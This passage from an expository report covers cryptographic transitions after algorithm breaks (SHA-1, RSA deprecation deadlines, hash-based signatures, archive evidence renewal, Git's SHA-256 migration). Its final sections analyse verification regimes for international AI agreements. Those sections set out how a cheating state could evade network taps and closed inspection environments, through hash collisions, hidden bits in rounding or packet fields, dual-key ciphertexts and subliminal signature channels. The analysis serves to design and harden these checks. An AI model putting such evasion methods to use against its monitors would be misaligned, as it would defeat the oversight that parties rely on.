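TLS 1.3 compromises by keeping negotiation but offering fewer choices. Its designers cut the hundreds of suites registered for earlier versions to five and moved the choice of key exchange into a separate short list. Housley's ideal is two mandatory suites with different foundations, so that the second is already on every machine when somebody breaks the first. He adds that both need regular use, since an unused backup may not work in an emergency. For late breaks, two mandatory suites seem better than a long menu or a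 single suite, because they remove the slowest part of the response, getting a substitute onto everyone's machines.

Agility still makes software more complicated, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that the extra options create more places to attack. They also point out that most security analyses examine a protocol with a particular set of algorithms and ignore the mechanism for switching between sets, even though Logjam attacked that mechanism.

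### How long SHA-1 has taken

Replacing an algorithm can be slow even when a substitute is ready, as it was with the hash function SHA-1. NIST had standardised SHA-256 in 2002, three years before the first serious attack on SHA-1.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Researchers announce a way to find SHA-1 collisions in about 2^69 steps, instead of the expected 2^80 |
| 2006 | NIST urges federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010 |
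| January 2016 | Public certificate authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox begin refusing those certificates |
| February 2017 | Google and the Dutch research institute CWI publish the first actual collision |
| End of 2030 | NIST's target for a complete move away from SHA-1 |

Browsers took almost 12 years to reject SHA-1 certificates, and did so only about a month before the first public collision. Retiring SHA-1 completely will take about 25 years if NIST's plan holds. The move from Triple DES to its successor, AES, took about as long. AES became a standard in 2001, and NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024.

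Housley found that writing the specifications and code for SHA-256 went fairly quickly, but that widespread use still took more than five years. Many software companies waited until their next major release to add the new function, and customers then had to install that release and change their settings. Owners of consumer devices often couldn't find an update, or none existed. Infrastructure providers waited to switch until their last client was ready.

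SHA-1 at least weakened gradually. Housley wrote in 2015 that algorithms rarely fail without warning, Barker and colleagues repeated the point ten years later, and the history of deployed algorithms supports them. But SIKE went from promising candidate to useless in under a month, and AI systems have since started to find attacks that specialists missed, so the fact that most past algorithms weakened gradually may be a poor guide to the next decade. If the 2005 attack on SHA-1 had been as efficient as the one on SIKE, website owners would surely have moved faster, but they would have had to replace the algorithm while forgers were already using the attack.

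### The deadlines for RSA and elliptic curves

The move to quantum-resistant algorithms is larger than either of those transitions because it affects every widely used public-key method. NIST set its timetable on 27 October 2026, in the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will *deprecate* RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and *disallow* them after 2035. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the owner of the data may keep using a deprecated algorithm after weighing the risk, but NIST's rules prohibit using a disallowed one for the purpose in question.

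The final version of NIST IR 8547 is stricter than the November 2024 draft. In the draft's table of signature schemes, reproduced by the North American energy standards body NAESB, NIST planned to deprecate only the weakest approved keys in 2030, such as 2,048-bit RSA. Stronger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, would have kept full approval until 2035. Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST now deprecates all approved key sizes after 2030. The change makes sense because a quantum computer able to break 2,048-bit RSA would probably not need to be much larger to break 3,072-bit RSA. It also gives organisations less reason to spend money moving from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit keys.

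The most sensitive federal systems have earlier deadlines. Executive Order 14412, signed in June 2026, and related budget-office rules require them to use quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. In 2025, Britain's NCSC set similar deadlines of 2031 for priority systems and 2035 for everything else.

These deadlines are tight by historical standards. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* cites NIST's estimate that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full integration. Counting from August 2024, this transition would end between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 deadline would therefore require nearly the fastest pace in that range, and the 2030 deadline allows only a little over six years.

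NIST chose the dates with quantum computers in mind, five weeks before the NSA's notice of 2 December. If Valsorda's reading of that notice is right, anyone who relies on X25519 alone shouldn't assume they can wait until 2030.

### Hardware that can't change

Algorithms are easier to replace in software than in hardware. An algorithm built into a chip's circuits can't be changed, which protects it from tampering but means that the only way to fix a flaw is to replace the chip. A phone company can mail its customers new SIM cards, but the security chip soldered into a laptop is deliberately much harder to replace. Unlike most chips, FPGAs let their owners reconfigure the circuits after installation.

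Many small devices have no way to receive updates, and others, such as satellites and remote sensors, are hard for engineers to reach. Large data-centre equipment can be just as hard to change, because it often uses special-purpose chips for speed, and changing the algorithm may mean replacing whole circuit boards. Medical and safety equipment usually needs to be recertified after a change, which adds time.

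Owners can partly protect equipment they can't change by using what Barker and colleagues call a crypto gateway. A hospital, for example, could put a small box next to an old scanner to add modern encryption to the scanner's traffic. The traffic would still lack that protection on the cable between the scanner and the box, and the box can't repair the scanner's own checks on its software.

Designers of new hardware can prepare for a replacement by including several algorithms, but space on a chip is limited. Barker and colleagues describe limited resources as the hardest obstacle to agility. They suggest designing algorithms that share components, such as a single hash circuit. Sharing saves space, but a flaw in a shared component could affect every algorithm that uses it. Barker and colleagues leave open which kinds of diversity matter most when a device can't have them all, and want cryptographers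 to settle this in future research.

If an algorithm can't be changed later, they advise using its most conservative version and planning for the device's whole lifetime. A processor in service from 2027 to 2042 needs a signature scheme that will still be secure in 2042.

### When the update signature breaks

Most devices that accept updates check each update's signature before installing it. The public key and the code that checks the signature are often in the *boot code*, the first instructions a device runs, and on many devices nobody can change them. If someone learns to forge that signature, the device will install whatever they send, and their first update could block later updates from the real manufacturer. The spying program Flame used a forged Microsoft signature to pose as a Windows update and spread between computers.

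A manufacturer that expects a break can send a last update under the old signature to install a new scheme. Devices have to install it before the break, because afterwards they can't distinguish it from a forgery. A machine that was switched off until after the break will still accept the old signature when it is turned on. If the old check is in permanent boot code, adding a stronger check to the software that loads afterwards doesn't help, because an attacker who can pass the first check can replace that software. The remaining options are to take the device offline, replace the chip, or send a trusted engineer to reinstall the software by hand and prevent further updates.

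The usual safeguard is to sign updates with a *hash-based signature*, which relies only on a hash function. Leslie Lamport invented the simplest kind in the 1970s. The signer picks 256 pairs of random 32-byte secrets and publishes the hash of each secret. To sign an update, the signer hashes it and reveals one secret from each pair, the left one if the corresponding bit of the hash is 0 and the right one if it is 1. A device hashes the revealed secrets and compares the results with the published hashes. To forge a signature on a different file, an attacker would need secrets the signer never revealed, and could get them only by running the hash function backwards.

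Such a key is safe for only one signature. A second signature would reveal both secrets in about half the pairs, and an attacker could combine them to sign other files. Ralph Merkle's solution is to prepare many one-time keys together. The signer hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one 32-byte value remains. The device stores only that value. With 1,024 one-time keys, each signature includes ten extra hashes, which let the device confirm that the key belongs to the set.

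LMS and XMSS, which NIST approved in 2020, work on this principle. LMS uses a more compact one-time scheme than Lamport's, and one key can sign about a million updates with signatures of less than 2 kilobytes each. Devices must hash the update anyway, so these schemes don't rely on any additional mathematical problem that somebody might solve. Neither Shor's algorithm nor an attack on lattices would help a forger.

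The signer must never use the same one-time key twice, but a signing machine restored from last week's backup may have no record of the keys it has used since then. NIST therefore requires signers to keep these keys in hardware that doesn't let anyone copy them out. SLH-DSA has so many keys that a harmful repetition is very unlikely, so the signer doesn't need to track which ones it has used, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes. In April 2026 NIST drafted more versions of SLH-DSA, with shorter signatures, for keys that sign only a limited number of messages.

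Hash-based signatures protect against a broken algorithm but not against a stolen key or a dishonest signer. A manufacturer can guard against theft by requiring two signatures from keys kept in different buildings and controlled by different people. It could also use a different signature scheme for each key, so that one theft or one mathematical break would not be enough to take over its devices. The boot code has to include both signature checks from the start, and two rival states sharing such a device would first have to agree on who holds each key.

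## Keeping old records trustworthy after a break

Replacing an algorithm protects only the records made afterwards. A hospital that moves from RSA to ML-KEM can re-encrypt its old files, which stops future thieves from reading them but doesn't protect copies already stolen. Old signatures and commitments are easier to keep trustworthy, provided their owners act before the break.

### How early to move

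An old algorithm has to last for the R years of a migration plus the S years that records must stay secret. If somebody will break it in T years, some records will leak too early when

S + R > T.

This is *Mosca's inequality*, named after Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argues that everyone has to migrate before large quantum computers exist, and that systems that protect long-term secrets should migrate even sooner.

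Suppose records must stay secret for 20 years and a six-year migration starts in January 2027. The last record sent under the old algorithm, at the end of 2032, must stay secret until the end of 2052, so the old algorithm has to last 26 years from the start of the migration. If it breaks after 15 years, at the start of 2042, that last record loses 11 of its 20 years of secrecy. In total, 11 years' worth of records leak early, from the start of 2022 to the end of 2032.

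A faster migration would reduce the damage but couldn't prevent all of it. Even if the organisation switched overnight in January 2027, the records from 2022 to 2026 would still leak early, because they need 20 years of secrecy and the algorithm has only 15 left. Whenever S alone is greater than T, it is already too late to protect some records by migrating.

The inequality is hard to apply because nobody knows T. Progress in quantum computing is at least visible, but a mathematical break can come without warning, as SIKE's did. T also ends when an adversary has the attack, which may be years before the public learns of it. With a hybrid, T ends only when every layer has been broken.

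Sometimes the owner can reduce S instead. A company that fears someone has recorded its passwords can change them, which makes the recording worthless. This doesn't work for information that can't be changed, such as a patient's diagnosis.

### Two attacks on an old commitment

Suppose a state commits to a training log in 2027 by publishing a hash of the log and a random string, and must open the commitment in 2037. Whether a break of the hash function in the meantime matters depends on the kind of attack.

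In a *collision attack*, the attacker creates two files with the same hash and can choose both. In a *second-preimage attack*, one file is fixed and the attacker has to find another with the same hash, which is much harder. With a perfect 256-bit hash, finding a second preimage takes about 2^256 steps, compared with about 2^128 for a collision. Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack even on MD5.

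If someone discovers a collision attack in 2036, a state that committed honestly can't use it to change the log. The state published the hash in 2027, so it would need a second file that matches that particular value. But a state that secretly knew the attack in 2027 could have prepared an accurate log and a cleaner one with the same hash, published the hash, and decided later which log to show.

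Nobody can tell the two cases apart by looking at the hash. Once the attack is public, the inspectors have to judge how long the state might have known about it. They may find clues in the log itself, because known collision attacks leave blocks of odd-looking data in both files, and software can recognise a known method from just one of them. The software could miss an unfamiliar method, and a human reader wouldn't notice such blocks among model weights, which also look random. A state that had to commit under two hash functions would have needed secret attacks on both to cheat.

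A second-preimage attack also endangers honest commitments. In 2036, the state could search for a false log that matches its hash from 2027. A rival could do the same to produce an incriminating log, then claim that the state had committed to it.

| Attack available by 2037 | State committed honestly in 2027 | State secretly knew the attack in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Still bound to its log | May have prepared two logs |
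| Second preimage | Can look for a false log | Can look for a false log |

### Why a signature needs a date

A forgery method discovered later casts doubt on old signatures because nothing in a signature proves when it was made. A forger can write any date in the message, including one before the signer's certificate expired, so neither the written date nor the expiry date helps.

The break also lets dishonest signers disown genuine records. For example, an inspector who regrets a report can call it a forgery, and nobody can use the signature to prove otherwise.

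Something outside the signature therefore has to establish the date. A *time-stamping authority* does this by signing the document's hash together with the current time, without needing to see the document. Someone who has kept the report in her own safe since 2027 doesn't need a timestamp herself, but she may need one to convince a third party. The authority's signature scheme can also be broken, and its timestamps are then as easy to forge as the report.

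### Renewing the evidence

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, addressed this problem for archives that must keep signed documents for 30 years or more. Their method, an internet standard known as RFC 4998, adds new evidence before the old evidence fails:

1. The archive hashes every document together with its signature and joins the hashes in a tree, as Merkle did with one-time keys. The single value that remains at the end is the tree's *root*.
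2. An authority timestamps the root. If the archive holds a million documents and combines hashes in pairs, the proof for any one document needs only 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes. The archive can delete a document without affecting the proofs for the rest.
3. Before the authority's signature scheme fails, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on it under a stronger scheme. This is *timestamp renewal*, and nobody has to touch the documents.
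4. Before the hash function fails, the archive reads all the original documents again and hashes them with a new function. It combines each result with a hash of the earlier evidence, builds a new tree and has the new root timestamped. This is *hash-tree renewal*.

Hash-tree renewal takes much more work than timestamp renewal because every document has to be read again and hashed with the new function. At one gigabyte per second, reading a petabyte of documents takes about 12 days, while a timestamp is only a few kilobytes. A new timestamp on the old root would not be enough, because it would prove only the root's age, and a forger with a second-preimage attack on the old hash function could produce a different document that fits the same root.

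To check a document, a verifier confirms that each timestamp was still valid when the archive obtained the next one, and that each hash function was still secure when the archive built the next tree. Only the latest timestamp has to be valid today. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptographic library, already has functions for both kinds of renewal, listed in its documentation under *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

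If the archive holds only encrypted documents, its evidence covers the ciphertext, so the owner can't switch to a new cipher without losing the proof. Someone might also find a second key that turns the same ciphertext into a different document. Gondrom and colleagues therefore advise using only encryption methods that rule this out.

A state can renew a commitment without showing anyone the log. This is an inference from the definitions, since RFC 4998 wasn't written for commitments. Suppose the state published h1 = H(r1 || log) in 2027, where r1 is a random string. Before H fails, it publishes h2 = H'(r2 || r1 || log), with a new hash function H' and a new random string r2. The inspectors can't yet check whether h2 was computed from the same log, but they can when the state opens the commitment, because one log has to fit both values.

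The new hash, h2, must cover the old random string, r1. If h2 covered only r2 and the log, the state could compute h2 from a false log, wait until H had failed badly enough, and then search for a new r1 that made the false log match h1.

### One report over 15 years

In this made-up example, RSA signatures become forgeable in 2034, and second-preimage attacks on SHA-256 become practical in 2039.

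| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Inspectors sign a report with RSA. The archive puts it in a SHA-256 tree and gets an RSA timestamp on the root |
| 2033 | RSA looks weak, so the archive gets an ML-DSA timestamp on the old timestamp |
| 2034 | RSA fails |
| 2038 | SHA-256 looks weak, so the archive hashes the report and all the evidence with SHA3-256 and gets another ML-DSA timestamp |
| 2039 | SHA-256 fails |
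| 2042 | The two sides dispute what the report said |

In 2042, a verifier can still authenticate the report by checking its evidence from newest to oldest, even though RSA and SHA-256, which originally protected it, are no longer secure. ML-DSA and SHA3-256 are still secure, so the report and its earlier evidence existed in 2038. SHA-256 was secure in 2038, so the 2033 timestamp belongs to this report and no other. RSA was secure in 2033, so the 2027 timestamp and the inspectors' signature are both genuine.

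Now suppose the archive doesn't renew the timestamp until 2035, a year after RSA failed. The new timestamp proves that the report existed in 2035, but by then anyone could have forged the inspectors' signature and the timestamp from 2027. The archive can no longer prove who wrote the report or that it dates from 2027. The same is true of every other document that relied on those signatures. Later renewals can't fix this, because they only preserve the evidence that existed in 2035.

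If the archive renews the signature on time but rehashes the report in 2040, a year after SHA-256 failed, the ML-DSA timestamp from 2033 is still genuine and proves that some file with this hash existed then. But somebody could have swapped the report for another with the same hash during 2039. If only collisions had become practical, an honestly written report would still be safe, and the doubt would be limited to documents whose authors might have prepared two versions.

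These dates also depend on the archive knowing when to act. Gondrom and colleagues make the archive or the document's owner responsible for watching for signs of weakness, but a secret attack may leave none. If a rival could forge RSA signatures from 2031, the renewal in 2033 was too late. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature schemes. This applies the hybrid principle to archives. It seems well worth the small amount of extra work, since an archive has no other protection against a break that nobody has announced. A second record would also have protected the report in both late cases, as long as that record was sound.

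### Git's move to SHA-256

Git, the program most software developers use to track changes, shows why rehashing old data can take many years. Git names each file by its SHA-1 hash. Each saved version of a project, called a *commit*, contains the names of its files and of the previous commit, so the hash of the latest commit depends on the whole history. When a maintainer signs a release, the signature covers only a commit's hash and relies on SHA-1 to protect the files and earlier commits.

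After researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, Git's developers switched to a version of SHA-1 hardened against that attack. They chose SHA-256 as the successor in 2018 and added experimental support for it in October 2020. At the end of 2026, SHA-1 is still the default. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), developers agreed in September to release version 2.98 in December, then 2.99 and 3.0 together in spring 2027. The first preview of 2.98 was out by 2 December, according to Nesbitt (2026) in *This Week in Source Control*. Git 3.0 will use SHA-256 by default for new projects but won't convert existing ones.

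The main technical difficulty is that each commit contains the hash that names the previous one, so changing one commit's name changes the name of every later commit. Git's transition plan has each converted project keep a two-way table of old and new names, so that its users can exchange work with people who haven't converted. The translation code was still far from finished in September 2025. brian m. carlson, who has written nearly all the SHA-256 code, estimated then that the work would take 200 to 400 patches, with about 100 done. carlson (2025), in *When should we release Git 3.0?*, suggested that the unfinished work might be a reason to delay the release.

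The planners also ruled out a flag day, which would require a project as large as the Linux kernel to switch all its developers, servers, testing systems and bug trackers at once. Most projects also depend on a hosting company. GitHub announced only a private beta for SHA-256 in September 2026, about a year after GitLab began supporting it. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon* describes a deadlock in which hosts wait for users to ask for SHA-256, while users wait until hosts support it.

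Chacon (2026), who writes for the Git software company GitButler, argues in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that the change will take everyone a great deal of time for almost no practical benefit. Chacon stresses that a collision attacker has to plan ahead by offering a harmless file, gaining people's trust, and later swapping in a malicious file with the same hash.

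That is a fair description of the risk to files already in Git, since nearly all of them have honest authors. But many projects accept files from strangers, and a stranger could prepare two files with the same hash, just as a state could prepare two logs. Chacon estimates that a collision costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. The slow pace of Git's transition is also a reason to start early. It has taken more than eight years since Git's developers chose SHA-256, so if they had waited for a second-preimage attack, old projects would have been exposed for most of a decade.

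The new default won't protect old signatures, and Git's plan explicitly excludes strengthening objects that people have already signed under SHA-1. But the planners did reject a simpler design in which commits using the new hash could still refer to old ones by their SHA-1 names, because nobody could then trust the old history without further work. RFC 4998 requires archives to rehash the original documents for the same reason.

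A maintainer could still protect a project's history by converting it to SHA-256 and signing the latest commit under the new hash, provided this is done before anyone can find second preimages for SHA-1. Judging from the file format, this signature would cover every earlier commit, along with any old signatures stored inside them. Signed releases are separate objects, so each would need a new signature. This would be close to a hash-tree renewal, except that without an independent timestamp, its date would depend on the maintainer's word.

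## Which broken components an AI verification regime could survive

An agreement to limit AI would use hashes, signatures and encryption inside buildings that one rival owns and the other distrusts. Whether it could survive a late break depends on which tool broke and which other checks do the same job, so answering the question requires a specific design. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya, is one of the more detailed designs published.

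### Taps, stored traffic and random checks

Cankaya has two rival states in mind as prover and verifier. The system works like this:

1. The verifier installs *network taps*, simple devices that copy passing data, on the wires between the AI servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic, one group of packets at a time.
2. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than strands of glass fused together, gives the prover a copy of the same light. The prover can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.
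3. The prover stores the traffic itself.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to bring the matching traffic into a closed environment, a few racks of isolated computers in the same building. They check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the AI computation and test whether it followed the rules.
5. The environment releases a short result, such as a pass.

One of Cankaya's requirements is "no single chain of trust". He doubts that governments would rely on commercial chip makers to resist foreign states or their own. The closed environment therefore contains at least three clusters of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers, share as little code as possible, and must all reach the same result before anything leaves. Ideally, each tap would also consist of several devices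 from different supply chains that check each other's hashes. The only parts that both sides have to trust are optical parts without logic, such as the splitters, which either side can test in a laboratory.

This applies the hybrid principle to suppliers instead of algorithms. But every device in the chain computes the same hash function, so an attack on that function would defeat them all at once, however different their chips are.

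*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the tap in more detail. A dishonest prover could hide messages in parts of a packet that senders may fill as they like, such as the number that starts each connection. A component called an *active warden* overwrites those parts with random values. To prevent either side from choosing the values, each side's device commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the warden uses the XOR of the two.

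The largest remaining hole comes from rounding rather than broken cryptography. Rounding can make an AI model's output vary slightly, and a prover could use that freedom to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, this adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. To prevent this, the closed environment must reproduce outputs exactly. Cankaya argues that most software for running models already allows exact reproduction. A commenter on his draft came to accept that for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on everything before it. Nobody has yet built the whole system and let experts attack it.

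### Breaking one part at a time

The following analysis is an inference from the design and from how the algorithms work. Cankaya's draft doesn't contain it.

| What breaks | Who gains | Effect on past records | Second layer | Main cost of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash: collisions | Prover | Only those it prepared in advance | Second hash function | Another circuit in every tap |
| Hash: second preimages | Prover | Any it still stores | Second hash function, or rehashing in time | Reading all the stored traffic |
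| Hash: leaks its input | Verifier | All the hashes it has kept | Commitments that hide unconditionally | More data and many random bits |
| Tap's signature | Prover; either side in a dispute | In doubt for outsiders | Countersigned copies | About 10 kilobytes a day |
| Encryption | Verifier | All the ciphertext it has recorded | Keeping evidence in the building | A closed environment at each site |
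| Chip attestation | Prover, sometimes verifier | Undated certificates are in doubt | Taps and repeated computation | New equipment at every data centre |
| Proof system: unsound | Prover | The verifier can check them again | Second proof system | More chips for proving |
| Proof system: leaks | Verifier | All the proofs it has kept | Proofs that hide unconditionally | Fewer systems to choose from |

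The hash function is the most important part, because the closed environment accepts any traffic that matches the hashes. A prover who secretly knew a collision attack could send forbidden packets through the tap and store harmless ones with the same hash. But the harmless packets must also be the exact output of a declared computation, and a language model's answer wouldn't contain the odd blocks that known collision attacks leave behind. Repeating the computation therefore limits the attack without stopping it, because the prover could still hide those blocks in data nobody can recompute, such as a photograph that a customer uploads and later downloads again.

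The prover could also use a second-preimage attack to search for harmless data that matches the hash of an old violation, although the same limit applies.

Both attacks become much harder if each tap computes both SHA-256 and SHA3-256. A tap that hashes every megabyte separately on a 100-gigabit link produces 12,500 hashes a second. Adding the second function raises its output from 0.4 to 0.8 megabytes a second, which is still less than 0.01% of the traffic. The harder requirement is a second circuit fast enough to keep up with the link. Cankaya considers fast SHA-3 circuits a mostly solved research problem, but he knows of no commercial product.

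Taps need both functions from the start because Cankaya wants them to be non-programmable, which leaves an attacker almost nothing to hack. If their hash function fails, engineers have to replace every tap while both sides watch. The old records need rehashing too. Under the worst-case assumptions of Cankaya and colleagues, a cluster of 200,000 chips would send out about 80 gigabytes a second, and rehashing a year of records at that speed would take another year.

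A spying verifier would benefit from a different failure, the discovery that the hash function reveals part of its input. The verifier holds a hash of everything that entered or left the data centre, and it can wait decades for that discovery. Even with a perfect hash, it could test guesses at short messages unless the tap mixes in a secret random string. Cankaya's draft describes the commitments only as signed hashes. The doubled Halevi-Micali commitment would solve both problems using 384 bytes per group of packets. For the tap above, that means 4.8 megabytes a second, plus about 19 million truly random bits a second. The prover could supply those bits itself, since they protect only its own secrets.

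The regime depends less on the tap's signature than on the hash. The signature stops the prover from swapping the hashes on their way to the verifier, but a prover who could forge it would still need access to a guarded cable. A forgery in 2036 can't change the list that the verifier received in 2027. It could make it hard for a third country to settle a dispute, because either side could then produce a false list with valid signatures. Both sides can prevent this by signing the same summary every day. A Merkle tree reduces a day's billion hashes to one 32-byte root, and signing the root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA takes about 10 kilobytes.

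Cankaya's design also limits the harm from broken encryption, because the evidence never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. He also considers a shared facility serving several data centres. Each centre would then send its most valuable secrets over a cable, and anyone who recorded the traffic could decrypt it after a late break. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would reduce that risk. Keeping the evidence on site removes it, but every data centre then needs its own closed environment and guards.

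Encryption can also help a cheating prover, even when nobody has broken it. Where the traffic inside a data centre is encrypted, the tap hashes the ciphertext and the prover stores the keys for later. The common cipher mode AES-GCM allows a sender to construct one ciphertext that decrypts to two different messages under two different keys. Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues used this in 2018 to defeat Facebook's system for reporting abusive attachments. A prover could construct such a ciphertext and show inspectors only the key that produces the harmless message. To prevent this, the prover would have to commit to each key when first using it, which takes only about 32 bytes per connection.

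An attack on chip attestation hardly affects Cankaya's design. The closed environment can use AI chips that neither side trusts, because a simple device belonging to the verifier gives the chip the inputs of a computation but withholds the result that the prover claimed, so a rigged chip lacks the answer it would need to fake. In a regime that did rely on attestation, a break would mainly help the prover, and taps and repeated computation would be the second layer. Cankaya wants the equipment for that layer to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. A break could also help the verifier if the closed environment relied on secure chips to keep the prover's model away from the verifier's software.

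Cankaya's backup plan is to replace the closed environment with zero-knowledge proofs once they are efficient enough. If a proof system turns out to be unsound, the verifier can recover most of what it lost by drawing a new sample from the same records and asking for proofs from another system. This is possible because the taps collect evidence separately from the method used to examine it. Cankaya estimates proof capacity from a published system that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a hundred chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's work broke the rules. A second proof system of similar speed would need another hundred chips.

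After a break, the parts that examine evidence are fairly easy to replace, but the hash function that commits to the evidence is not. A regime with three proof systems but only one hash function would therefore have redundancy where it is less needed.

### A key for each side

Gustavus Simmons spent years on a similar problem at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons. The United States wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests with seismometers buried on Soviet soil. It needed to know that the readings were genuine, and the Soviet Union needed to know that the instruments sent nothing else. Encryption would have prevented the Soviets from forging the readings, but also from inspecting them. Sandia's engineers therefore left the readings unencrypted and added an authentication code that only the American side could produce.

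This satisfied the two parties but gave a third country no reason to believe the Americans, who could produce the codes and so could have invented a suspicious reading. In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed that several devices authenticate every reading, each with a different participant's key. Each participant has to trust only the device it contributed. A forgery would go unnoticed only if all the participants colluded, so outsiders can believe the data too.

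The taps' daily summary could work the same way, with one signature from each side. It might seem that if the two sides chose different algorithms, they would also have a hybrid. But the prover already holds one of the keys, so it needs to break only the verifier's algorithm to forge the pair. Protection against late breaks requires each side to sign with a hybrid of its own. (This is an inference, since Simmons was concerned with dishonest key holders and not with broken algorithms.)

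Simmons also discovered that an authentication code can carry a secret message. In the late 1970s, American planners were considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count missiles without learning which of about 1,000 silos held them. Simmons noticed that the proposed codes let the sender choose among several valid values for the same message. A device could use that choice to transmit hidden bits, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. He called this a *subliminal channel*.

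Modern signatures have the same weakness. ML-DSA and Ed25519 both allow many valid signatures on one message. The prover can check that the tap's signature is valid, but not whether it was selected to carry hidden data. Adding a second signature of this kind to guard against a late break gives a dishonest tap a second covert channel. A hash-based signature avoids the problem, because the signer fixes all its secrets before it has seen any traffic. The standard scheme LMS adds a random string to each message, but both sides could choose that string together, as they do for the active warden. With one signature a day, a tree of 32,768 one-time keys would last almost 90 years.

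### How another check can leak secrets

The subliminal channel is one case of a conflict between catching cheats and keeping secrets that affects the whole design. One working check out of several is enough to catch a cheat, but a secret is safe only if every device that handles it is secure. A third cluster in the closed environment makes it harder for the prover to fake a result, but it also gives a third machine access to the prover's model.

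The two sides can tolerate very different amounts of leakage. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold the prover's hidden channels below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But he warns that even a few bits may matter if they leak from the closed environment, where the verifier's own machines handle model weights and customer data.

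Comparing the clusters' results creates a small channel for leaking information. If the verifier's cluster deliberately gives a wrong answer, the clusters disagree and no result leaves, which the verifier outside can notice. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate.

One bit is probably too low. Suppose the environment performs 10,000 checks a day and the agreement tolerates one fault a day. The verifier's cluster can choose which check to spoil, and that choice conveys about 13 bits. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 20 days. The verifier could then read any traffic protected by that key that it had recorded outside the building. Releasing one combined result at the end of each day would cut the leak to about a bit a day, but the verifier would learn of a violation later and in less detail.

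Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that the taps and sensors themselves could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, and that the prover scan the devices and take a random sample apart. All these precautions take time and labour, and each layer that a cautious verifier adds takes more.

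### Six layers and what they share

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, offer the fullest account of how different kinds of checks could reinforce each other. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself:

- security features inside AI chips, which sign records of the chips' work
- network taps
- analog sensors, which measure things such as power use
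- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They call these layers "largely independent". For late breaks, that is true of the layers that rely on machines and those that rely on people. A collision in SHA-256 doesn't help an engineer lie convincingly to an inspector, and a state that exploited one would need specialists who might talk. The one exception is that someone could record a whistleblower's encrypted messages and later break the encryption, exposing the whistleblower. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings, which don't produce messages that could be recorded and decrypted.

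The three technical layers are much less independent. Taps and sensors only collect data, which somebody has to analyse on computers that both sides can trust. Baker and colleagues call these *trusted clusters*, and the signed records from the chips may end up there too. A flaw in one cluster could therefore affect the results of all three layers. The layers would probably also use the same hash functions and signature schemes, since there are few standard ones to choose from. Shared causes of failure like these make it misleading to multiply small probabilities.

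The components can even work against each other. Many AI chips have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which encrypts data moving between chips. The data a tap collects is then unreadable unless the prover hands over the keys or turns the feature off, and Baker and colleagues consider both options. Strengthening the taps may therefore weaken the protection the chips provide.

None of the technical layers can examine a data centre that nobody knows about. Chips could block forbidden work, but the verifier would first have to find the factories that make them and the older chips already in use. Chip security cannot replace the satellite images and human sources that Baker and colleagues expect the verifier to rely on for this.

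The layers that rely on people also share a weakness. A state can make whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying all less effective by restricting a violation to a small, closely watched group. OpenAI credited 85 core contributors for GPT-4 and Google credited 712 for Gemini, so a project of that size would be difficult to keep secret. But Baker and colleagues expect teams to shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

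The six layers look more like two or three when the aim is to survive a late break. One group depends on chips and cryptography, and another depends on the prover's own staff. Intelligence agencies are partly independent of both because they can work without the prover's cooperation.

Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Tapping the links between individual chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the industry. If a flaw in the chips' security features turned out to be permanent, replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

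### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

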